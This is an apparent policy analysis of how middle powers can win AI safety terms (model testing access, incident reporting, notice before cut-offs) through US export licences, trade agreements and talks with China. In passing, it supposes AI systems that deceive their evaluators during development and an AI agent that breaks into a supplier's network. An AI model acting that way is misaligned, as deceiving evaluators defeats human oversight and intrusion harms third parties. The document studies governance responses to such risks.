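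During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States concluded an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. Both deals contain terms against passing sensitive technology to adversaries, according to people who described them to Bloomberg. Under both deals, every chip shipment still needed permission from the US Commerce Department.

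The department granted that permission in stages. It first let American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, use advanced chips for projects in the UAE. Smith said that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions". In November 2025 the department approved the sale of the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors each to G42 and its Saudi rival Humain. It required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. Humain had already publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

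In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that grants export licences, took the UAE off two lists of states that raise weapons-proliferation concerns and put it on a list of favoured partners. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the bureau justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its commitments to protect American technology. The upgrade made several general exceptions to the licensing rules available for exports to the UAE.

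But the bureau kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips and exempted only named recipients, which Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists. The exemption covers Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies. It also covers eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Oracle but not Anthropic. Other Emirati firms must apply, and the bureau judges each one on American security and foreign-policy interests, including its record of compliance. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 received approval for only 270 days, until early April 2027. By then they must have become "U.S. companies" or applied for approval like other Emirati firms.

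The UAE's largest AI company therefore has to satisfy the US bureau each time its approval comes up, unless it changes its corporate nationality. If the bureau refuses, the UAE's leaders can cite the 2025 partnership in an appeal to the White House, but as far as is publicly known, the partnership gives them no legal remedy.

### How the United States checks for diversion

Diversion used to mean smuggling chips to China. A Chinese company can now get much of the same benefit by renting chips in a third country, and in November 2026 the bureau issued a rule against this. The rule applies to data centres worldwide, including those in middle powers that have signed no agreement with the United States.

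An American supplier that wants to sell AI servers to a data centre in Norway must ask the operator who its customers are and who ultimately owns or controls them, and must keep records of the answers. The supplier needs a licence if the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, to companies whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another state under an American arms embargo. That is the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those 750 chips equal about 2 percent of the number approved for G42 in 2025, and an even smaller share of their computing power, because G42's chips are newer and faster.

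The operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because linked data centres count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the operator refuses to describe its customer checks, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company.

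The duties continue after delivery. If the Norwegian operator takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, it must itself get American permission. The supplier must warn the operator of this at the time of sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face an additional rule because the bureau considers diversion more likely there. Advanced chips sent to any of the five need a licence unless the recipient is an American company, which must then report every month. Singapore was included even though it signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same month. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting.

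All these checks concern who uses the chips, so a data centre could pass every one of them while an approved customer trained a model to design pathogens. The checks would still help with safety if governments chose to use them for it, because an operator that has to find out whether a customer is training models for a Chinese company is already asking what its customers train.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and that it had lobbied for a new statute to change this. A court could conclude that the bureau lacked the authority to issue the rule without that statute. The rule also took effect on 19 November 2026 before any public comment, and the bureau is taking comments until January 2027.

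That speed matters for a middle power. Sweden and Japan can expect 180 days' notice before the United States ends a non-binding memorandum, but the rules their data centres depend on changed within a week of publication.

### American limits on foreign access to models

A country that obtains American chips still depends on American developers for access to their closed models. Foreign customers normally use these models through the developer's own service, and the developer can switch it off wherever the servers are, as Anthropic did in June 2026 under American export controls.

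Neither those controls nor the White House's reported request to delay British testing in September came from a published rule that a foreign government could have read in advance. The Biden administration had issued such a rule in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which included controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed it, including the control on weights.

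The removal of the standing barrier appears to help foreign users, but it also leaves a middle power with nothing to negotiate an exemption from. Japan could ask for an exception for its AI Safety Institute under a published control, but the June restriction came in a private letter to one company. To protect its testers against another letter, Japan would need the Commerce Department to commit in a regulation that such letters will not cover named partner institutes, or will apply to them only after a set number of days' notice.

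The best argument for requiring notice before a cut-off is that Washington wants to export American AI. A hospital system that lost its AI model overnight in June will hesitate to buy another American one, and Helberg's "global default" depends on such customers. A government asking for notice can therefore present it as a term that helps American companies sell. A serious counterargument from the American side is that officials who discover a model can break into power grids will not want to give every customer in 35 countries 30 days' warning. An exception for a few testing bodies, which need the model because it is dangerous, is easier to defend than a general promise to customers.

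### Trading data-centre sites for guaranteed access

Some middle powers have land and electricity that American companies need, and one proposal is to trade these for a guarantee of continued access to frontier models. Forethought's idea of buying guarantees with capital and Leicht's of framework agreements with developers are similar. Continued access would help the host's hospitals, banks and cyber-defenders prepare for what attackers can do with the same models, though the guarantee would not itself be a safety provision. The host could also ask for early access for its testers in the same negotiation.

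The UAE has made the largest trade of this kind. Under the published terms, it received chips for approved recipients but no guarantee of access to any model. The statements with India and with the 35 economies also mention access to computing power but no right to use a particular model.

A host country could protect itself better by reserving part of a data centre's computing capacity for local users. In a hypothetical deal, a country provides the site for a one-gigawatt data centre, and the contract reserves a tenth of the capacity. If the developer later withdraws its newest model, local users can run an open-weight model on the reserved chips. They lose some quality but can keep their services running.

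The reserved share also depends on American consent. In the UAE, and in the five countries with the new licence requirement, US export law covers transfers of chips within the country as well as shipments into it. If the American operator left, the host could not lawfully give the chips to a local firm that lacked American approval. A government that seized them would keep the hardware for a while, but it would lose access to repairs and new chips, and would probably damage its wider relations with Washington. The host is better off agreeing in advance which company would take over the reserved capacity, and getting that company approved before construction begins.

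Hosting also increases the risk that model weights will be stolen. A developer that stores its best model's weights in another country has another site to protect, so it will either demand strict security there or keep the model at home. A host that insists on running the newest model within its borders should expect American guards, American auditors and limits on which of its own officials may enter the site.

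### Whether a licence or contract could bind both sides

An export licence can fairly easily include safety duties owed to the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could approve a data centre on condition that the operator keeps the developer's misuse monitoring switched on and reports serious incidents. The operator already has to check its customers, and some recipients already file monthly reports, so the extra work would be modest. The bureau would have to connect each duty to national security or foreign policy. It could do this for models that help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, but would struggle to do it for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

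The bureau could also use a licence to require the operator to give the host government a copy of every incident report it sends to Washington. The UAE would then hear about a failure in Abu Dhabi at the same time as the Americans. But only the bureau could enforce this condition, because a licence is a US permission issued to a company and the host government is not a party to it. The bureau could also remove the condition at any time. And the condition would not oblige the US government to share what it learns from its own tests.

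A contract between the host government and an American company can bind both of them. The company might promise early access for testers, incident reports and advance notice of major changes to a model, while the host promises security, customer checks and confidentiality. Either could take the other to arbitration. However, if the US government orders the company to stop performing, the contract will normally excuse it. The host could prepare for this by requiring a refund, continued access to an older model where the law allows, and immediate notice of any order that the company may lawfully disclose. Microsoft's agreement with G42 suggests that companies will accept binding terms on responsible AI when a large enough deal depends on them.

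The host country also controls permits that data centre operators need, such as those for land use, grid connections and doing business. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia could also require operators to report serious AI incidents at their sites. This duty would bind them under Malaysian law, and the US government could not remove it. But it would not give Malaysia access to test results held in the United States, and a demanding rule might lead the next operator to build in Thailand instead.

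A two-way arrangement would therefore have to combine an American licence setting out Washington's requirements for the operator, a host-country permit setting out the host's, and a contract for access to models. The host would still need Washington to promise notice before blocking the company.

It matters which American office makes that promise. The White House science office signed Japan's memorandum, and the secretary of state signed Sweden's. The Commerce Department issues the licences and houses CAISI, so it is the obvious partner for a deal that links chips to testing. But the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its November rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A middle power that wants a promise about licences to last should ask the Treasury and the National Security Council to approve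 it as well.

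## Putting safety terms into trade agreements

A middle power that wants more than a memorandum could put its safety provision into a trade agreement. Trade agreements bind both governments, usually include a procedure for settling disputes, and put each side's exports at risk if it breaks the terms. But they limit what a government may demand from foreign companies, and some of these limits could stop a middle power from testing American models under its own law.

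### How a trade agreement enforces a promise

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, has a fairly typical procedure for settling disputes. A government that suspects a breach first asks for consultations. If there is no solution after 75 days, it can take the case to a panel of independent experts, who have 150 days to draft a report and 30 more to finish it. The governments then have 45 days to agree on a remedy. If they can't, the winner may withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value, usually by raising tariffs.

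Suppose the USMCA obliged each government to warn the others of serious AI incidents, and Washington hid one. Canada would need about ten months, plus the time it takes to appoint a dispute panel, to win the right to retaliate, and by then the warning would be worthless. The procedure could still deter Washington from hiding an incident, but only if Washington expected losing the case to hurt it.

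Two earlier cases give reason to doubt that panels could enforce safety terms against a large economy. In a ruling made public in January 2023, a panel found that the United States had misread the rules on North American content in cars. The United States did not change its reading over the next two years, and neither Canada nor Mexico retaliated. In December 2024 another panel ruled against Mexico, which had banned genetically modified corn in tortillas on health grounds. Mexico withdrew the measures within two months. Two cases prove little, but they fit the general expectation that a large economy can ignore a panel more easily than a small economy that depends on exports to the larger one.

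The corn case should also worry AI regulators because Mexico lost partly for lack of a proper risk assessment. A government that restricts a frontier model as a precaution may have to show similar evidence, and the developer holds most of the evidence about an unreleased model.

### What a source-code clause forbids

Trade rules may also make that evidence harder to get. A source-code clause limits a government's power to demand access to software code or algorithms. Negotiators developed these clauses mainly to stop governments, particularly China's, from making foreign companies reveal their technology to enter a market. Japan accepted one in its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States. The Biden administration stopped promoting these clauses at the World Trade Organization in October 2023, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

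Article 19.16 of the USMCA, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars members from demanding the source code of software owned by a company from another member, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The second paragraph lets a regulator or court demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

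Suppose Canada passed a law requiring developers to give a public body a frontier model's weights and the results of their own safety tests before releasing the model there. The demand for test results would probably be allowed, because a report on how often a model helped testers plan a cyber-attack is neither source code nor an algorithm.

The weights are a harder case. The chapter does not define source code, but programmers use the term for instructions that people write and can read, whereas weights are numbers produced by training. The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A developer could argue that a trained model fits this definition, since it turns a question into an answer through a long series of calculations. Canada could reply that the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and that the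 weights are in a separate file. Canada has the better argument on the wording, but a panel would also consider the purpose of the clause, and weights are the kind of commercial secret that its drafters wanted to protect. Testers also need code to run the weights, and if that code belongs to the developer, the clause covers it.

Canada might then rely on the exception for regulators. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, objects that the exception requires a specific investigation, so a regulator may get access only after harm has occurred, and may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. This reading is probably too narrow, because the exception also covers inspections and examinations, which bank supervisors, for example, carry out routinely before anything goes wrong. Canada would have a good case if a regulator opened an examination of one named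 model before release, but a weaker one if it placed a standing duty on every developer to hand over every model, because the examination must be "specific".

The exception has two other, clearer limits. It covers regulatory bodies and courts, and most AI testing institutes are neither. It also provides for disclosure to the regulator itself, which limits audits by outsiders, as Public Citizen notes.

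| What the law requires before release | Does the ban apply? | Does the regulators' exception help? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting testers question the model on the developer's servers | No | Not needed |
| Internal test results | Probably not | Not needed |
| Weights alone | Doubtful | Probably, if a regulator examines one named model |
| Weights and the developer's code for running them | Yes, at least for the code | Probably, on the same condition |
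| Source code for a private auditor | Yes | Probably not |

Much of the testing that institutes already do falls in the first row, so a source-code clause leaves much safety work unaffected. The clause becomes an obstacle when testers need to look inside a model or remove its safeguards themselves.

Canada could also defend its law under the USMCA's general exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, or under its security exception, which largely leaves the judgement to the government that invokes it. No panel has applied either to an AI law. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's current review. However, it reports finding no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government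 texts.

A short addition to the clause would settle the doubt:

> Nothing in this Article prevents a Party from requiring the developer of an AI model, before or after release, to give a body that the Party designates (a) access to the model for safety testing, including its weights and any code needed to run it, and (b) the results of the developer's own safety tests. The Party shall keep this information confidential. The developer may provide access on its own systems if the body can carry out its tests there.

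The words "a body designated by that Party" would let Canada choose its safety institute or an independent auditor, and "before or after release" would mean it doesn't have to wait for an accident. Because the Americans will worry about theft, the last sentence lets a company keep the weights in its own building as long as the testers can do their work. The exception would not give Canada a right to block a model that fails the tests. A law that did so would still have to comply with the rest of the agreement, including the rule against treating foreign digital products worse than domestic ones.

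### AI articles in digital economy agreements

Some trade agreements already contain articles on AI. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea later joined, commits its members to "endeavour to" promote frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. Members should also try to take account of internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. The UK and Singapore signed a digital economy agreement in 2022 with a similar AI article, under which they cooperate on governance and share experience.

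These articles use the word "safe", which the American technology deals mostly avoid, but they don't require anyone to test a model or report an incident. To win a dispute, a government would have to show that its partner had made no attempt to follow them. The UK-Singapore agreement's AI article only encourages regulators, and the agreement's firmest rule on software is a source-code clause that restricts them. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement has no source-code clause.

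The articles are still useful as a starting text. Officials can cite them when they ask for staff and money for joint work, and a negotiator can turn "endeavour to promote" into a duty to hold one joint evaluation a year. China applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2021, so rejecting that agreement's wording in bilateral talks would be awkward.

### What Malaysia promised the United States

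Since October 2025 the United States has been signing what it calls agreements on reciprocal trade, in which a partner accepts American demands in return for lower tariffs. By March 2026 it had signed eight, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026). It also had looser framework deals with Japan, South Korea, India and the EU, among others.

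Malaysia signed its reciprocal trade agreement with the United States early, on 26 October 2025. Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, recounts that President Trump announced a 24 percent tariff on Malaysian goods that April and cut it to 19 percent in August as talks progressed. The trade ministry, MITI, said it wanted to protect exports and jobs. The agreement's main text (The American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025) never mentions AI, but several articles would affect how Malaysia could govern it.

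Article 3.4 is broader than the USMCA's source-code clause. Malaysia may not require American companies to give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. Model weights are surely proprietary knowledge, and unpublished test results probably are too, but the exception for regulators covers only source code and algorithms expressed in it. On a literal reading, Malaysia could require a developer to show an inspector its source code, but not its weights or test results, as a condition of staying in the market. Separate exceptions cover government purchases, software used in critical infrastructure, and financial supervision. Under the first, a Malaysian ministry could insist on seeing test results before buying a model for its own use.

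Article 2.2 requires Malaysia to admit American goods without further conformity assessment if they meet American or international standards. This would probably cover a surgical robot containing an AI system, and Malaysia would have trouble requiring its own test of that system if American rules did not require one. The article would not cover a chatbot accessed over the internet.

Malaysia also promised not to discriminate against American digital services. A footnote confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, which should protect an ordinary safety law. But a law that applies only above a very high compute threshold would apply almost entirely to American and Chinese companies, and American officials could call that discrimination even if the law never mentioned nationality.

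Other articles concern third countries. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It is unclear whether this means the controls in force at signature or those in force at any given time. On the second reading, Malaysia would have accepted rules it had not seen, such as the American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies or a future ban on sharing a model's weights. Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricted a Chinese AI service on security grounds and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to adopt an equivalent restriction or agree on a timetable for one.

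Suppose Malaysia then wanted an agreement with China on testing models and reporting incidents. If the two put it into a digital trade agreement that jeopardised "essential U.S. interests", Malaysia would first have to consult the United States. If they put it into a new bilateral free-trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardised those interests, the United States could end its own agreement with Malaysia and restore the original tariff. The US agreement doesn't define essential interests or specify who decides when a deal threatens them. A memorandum between two testing bodies would trigger neither article. But Malaysia also promised to cooperate in restricting dealings with companies on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist that has included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI since January 2025, so a Malaysian institute that signed a testing contract with Zhipu could expect a complaint.

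These terms vary by partner. According to Supply Chain Dive, Guatemala's agreement lets the United States withdraw if Guatemala signs a free-trade agreement with a non-market economy, while El Salvador's and Argentina's contain no such right. Two days after Malaysia signed its agreement with the United States, it and the other Southeast Asian states signed an upgraded trade agreement with China that includes a digital chapter. The termination clause in Malaysia's agreement with the United States covers only bilateral agreements, so it arguably doesn't apply to this regional one.

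The agreement has none of the USMCA's enforcement mechanisms. Either side may act under its own law if it thinks the other has failed to comply, and must seek consultations first only "when practicable". The text does not prevent new tariffs for reasons of security or unfair trade. If Malaysia had obtained a safety provision in this agreement, it could have enforced the provision only by penalising the United States on its own.

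### After the Supreme Court ruling

Malaysia had not ratified the agreement when, on 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind President Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Washington then imposed the same 10 percent tariff on all countries, so Malaysia's concessions no longer gave it an advantage, as The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling* pointed out. On 15 March the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". The government backed away from that declaration the next day, then confirmed it the day after, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that neither side had given written notice of termination.

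According to an analysis on the Singapore-based site Fulcrum, the articles on digital trade and economic security may have survived the ruling because they never depended on the emergency law. That matters for partners that have ratified, but Malaysia has not, and its agreement enters into force only after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. Until then, under the rules in the Vienna Convention, a signatory's main duty is not to defeat the purpose of the treaty. That duty ends once the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join, which Malaysia arguably did through Johari's statement.

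The agreement has nevertheless kept much of its practical force. On 24 July the United States replaced the uniform levy with duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the administration penalise foreign practices it finds unreasonable. The rate is 10 percent for Malaysia and 12.5 percent for Singapore. Yusof reports that Malaysia's lower rate depends on promised reforms against forced labour, which an article of the agreement also covers. On 25 November the administration proposed a further duty of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods over excess manufacturing capacity. It would consider a duty of up to 25 percent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the reciprocal agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*.

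Johari responded by invoking the agreement he had declared void, arguing that Malaysia had been the first to sign and that Washington had promised it a 19 percent rate, as The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. Both governments are thus appealing to an agreement that binds neither of them. The economist Geoffrey Williams says Malaysia weakened its own position by retreating from the deal, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*.

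Argentina chose to repair its agreement with the United States, and in October 2026 the two countries removed the references to the struck-down tariffs so that the Argentine Congress could ratify the rest, as UA.News' *Argentina and US amend trade deal for ratification* reports. An article in Malaysia's agreement also allows either side to request reasonable modifications, which the other must consider in good faith. If Malaysia returns to the agreement, it could use that article to ask for an exception for regulators as wide as the ban.

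### Tariffs as leverage for safety

The Section 301 tariffs that the US Trade Representative proposed in November would apply to 14 economies. They show how much tariff treatment now depends on keeping the US government satisfied. The rates reported in Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) are not final, and public hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

| Economy | Proposed rate | Alternative rate | What would trigger the alternative |
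|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Up to 15% | Up to 20% | Unsatisfactory consultations and commitments |
| South Korea | Up to 15% | Up to 25% | The same |
| Singapore | Up to 20% | 10% | A reciprocal trade agreement |
| India | Up to 25% | 17% | A reciprocal trade agreement |

These talks may be an opportunity, because the United States wants a great deal from tariff negotiations, while a government that asks for incident notification on its own has little to bargain with. Malaysia, for instance, agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. Singapore could offer market access that Washington values and ask for a duty to warn in return. The clause would be a very small concession for American negotiators compared with the rest of the package, and a later administration that dropped it would risk losing Singapore's concessions.

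The argument against putting safety terms in a trade agreement is that they would then depend on every other dispute in the package, as the British technology deal did in December 2025. Malaysia's agreement collapsed over the US president's tariff powers. If it had included a duty to report AI incidents, that duty would have ended too, even though AI systems had become no safer.

Linkage also gives the two sides unequal power. The US Trade Representative alone would judge whether Malaysia's or Japan's commitments were satisfactory. The United States could raise tariffs on Japanese cars if it found that Japan had done a poor job of guarding model weights as promised. If the United States failed to warn Japan about a dangerous model, Japan could in principle raise tariffs too, but that would start a trade war with the country that protects it militarily.

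The United States has also pressed its trading partners to drop or limit their digital rules. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In November 2025, South Korea promised that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. An American industry association now wants the USMCA review to address Canada's laws on streaming and online news and Mexico's rules on cloud services for financial firms, according to ICPA. A Canadian law on testing frontier models could easily join that list. So far, tariff pressure has been much more effective at removing partners' digital rules than at getting Washington to accept new obligations, though there is no public record of a partner seriously trying to trade tariff concessions for an AI safety clause.

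A middle power should use trade talks mainly to protect its freedom to legislate. The exception for safety testing has to be in the trade agreement because the source-code clause is there. The agreement also has to preserve the middle power's right to sign testing arrangements with other countries. Joint evaluations and incident notification are safer in a separate text. If Washington will agree to a duty to warn only as part of a tariff deal, the middle power should accept it there and add a sentence that keeps the duty in force for a fixed period after either side suspends or ends the rest of the deal.

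## Negotiating with China

A government that has kept its freedom to sign testing arrangements with other countries might want one with China, whose companies build most of the leading models outside the United States. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. But the texts Beijing has agreed with France and Britain give officials very little to do, and anyone can already download many of the Chinese models a foreign institute would want to test.

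### What France and Britain agreed with Beijing

China and France issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance on 6 May 2024, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Paris. It is a political text in which both governments promise to promote secure, reliable and trustworthy AI, according to Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024). China Daily reported that they also agreed to help other states, particularly developing countries, deal with cyber threats that include AI. This is the closest thing to a task in the published summaries, but it concerns third countries, and French testers gained no stated right to anything from a Chinese developer.

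China followed up on the declaration by inviting France to its World AI Conference in July 2024. A network of Chinese AI safety institutions first appeared around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, though this may have been unrelated to the declaration. When President Macron visited China in December 2025, 19 months after the declaration, the two governments cited it in the preamble of the *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. None of the statement's five points contains a commitment on AI, but one records that France "attaches importance to and appreciates" China's Global Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme of Xi's.

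Britain began with trade. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's visit in January 2026 brought $2.2 billion in export deals and $2.3 billion in market access deals, in sectors that include AI. The documents listed by the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee include one on cooperation in conformity assessment, which means checking that products meet technical standards.

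China and Britain held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, chaired by Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office. They supported "stronger practical cooperation" and agreed to stay in touch on global governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). The British format is probably more useful than the French one, because it included China's internet regulator and three other Chinese agencies, and officials can repeat it without a state visit. However, "practical cooperation" is vague, and MLex's list of participants includes no testing body from either country.

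### Who could keep a Chinese promise

Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes, and China has no single testing office like CAISI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls online content and algorithms, and developers of large language models must pass its security assessments. The industry ministry handles technical standards, the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment, and the science ministry funds research. The police, the state security ministry and the army each have their own cyber experts.

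The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct any of these bodies. Sun is also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026), so foreign governments have a contact, but they can't assume that he could make the CAC hand over a test report. A useful agreement would name the CAC, or whichever agency has the information, as the body that must act.

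Naming the CAC creates another difficulty, because the CAC might treat a chatbot that discusses a banned political subject as a serious safety incident. The CAC's head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The partner should therefore specify the harms it means, which it can take from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2025. The framework covers misuse in cyber-attacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control. NIST's description of CAISI does not mention loss of control, so on this subject a middle power may find it easier to agree on wording with Beijing than with Washington.

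The closest Chinese counterpart to UK AISI for testing is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that appeared in Paris. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Shanghai laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. The Beijing academy is on the US Entity List, so a partner that has promised Washington to respect that list would do better to work with the Shanghai laboratory.

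These institutes cannot make a company cooperate. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that many of China's most experienced testers have no authority to demand a company's most advanced model or inspect its internal records. A foreign institute would need one partner that can run tests and another that can compel companies to cooperate.

Chinese developers would probably follow the orders. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing. Officials from the CAC and the development commission have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. A Chinese official with the right authority could therefore require access to a model, while American officials can only request it. Officials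 could also use this power to silence a company, so a Chinese developer would be much less likely than Anthropic to let a foreign institute test its models without official approval.

### What open weights leave to negotiate

Access to a model is usually the most valuable thing a testing institute can ask for, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and China can neither charge for that access nor revoke it. China therefore has less leverage over a foreign institute than the United States has, and the institute has less reason to make concessions.

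Downloading a model on its release day gives testers no head start, because attackers can get it the same day. The developer of a closed model can block a dangerous user or switch the model off, but nobody can recall published weights, and Lee and Hedlin note that developers who publish them see far less of how people use or misuse their systems. Two weeks' notice is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. It is most useful to countries that lack early access to American models, because they may first encounter a dangerous ability in a Chinese release.

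Test results are the second thing to ask for. Testers can measure the finished model's knowledge of pathogens, but they cannot learn from its weights whether an earlier version tried to deceive its evaluators or which dangerous abilities the company tried to train away. Chinese regulators already hold some assessments through the country's registration system, but it is uncertain how useful these would be to a foreign institute, since Sheehan notes that the early Chinese rules were mainly about controlling information online.

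A middle power should also ask for incident reports, because examining a model's weights cannot reveal, for example, that an AI agent running on a Chinese company's own servers has broken into a supplier's network.

The bargaining would change if Beijing began to restrict releases. Lee and Hedlin describe a new framework from Concordia and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) that sorts models into three zones. A company can publish a green-zone model in full. It releases a yellow-zone model in stages, gives access to authorised researchers, or keeps the model on its own service while it assesses the weights. It withholds a red-zone model until a review is complete. If Chinese regulators adopted something like this, the best Chinese models would no longer be openly available for testing, and a place among the authorised researchers would be worth making concessions for. A middle power could ask for that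 place now, while Beijing gives up little by granting it. Z.ai is also on the Entity List, so an arrangement through a Chinese regulator would be safer than a contract with the company.

China's 2023 proposal for global AI governance, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, also contains a principle that foreign regulators can use: those who provide AI products and services to other countries should respect their sovereignty, strictly obey their laws and accept their jurisdiction. If Brazil passed a law on reporting AI incidents, it could ask China to confirm in a bilateral text that Chinese providers will comply. Chinese diplomats would find it awkward to refuse their own wording. The same passage opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's politics, which Beijing could cite against a foreign chatbot that criticises the Party, so Brazil should limit the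 promise to the law it names. Even then, the law would be hard to apply to a company that publishes model weights on the internet and has no office or customers in Brazil.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China's most advanced talks on AI incidents are with the United States. The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the process did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society says this was because the delegations consisted of diplomats and security officials who lacked technical expertise and had no authority over frontier models.

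The talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The two presidents took up the idea in Washington that week, but their governments have described the results of each meeting differently.

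| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No parallel statement by the time Asia Society wrote | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | Continued dialogue, joint prevention of misuse, and AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | No major military operation without a human involved | Closer communication on AI safety risks, and AI always under human control |

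The Chinese account of May comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and War on the Rocks (2026) quotes both September statements. The Chinese account of November is in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American account comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day.

In mid-November the incident channel was still not working, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to VOA, which cited Reuters. The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not visibly change that. Bessent's main news was the understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement. Bessent described it inconsistently, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI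 makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but comply with the second, and without a text neither government can show which version it accepted.

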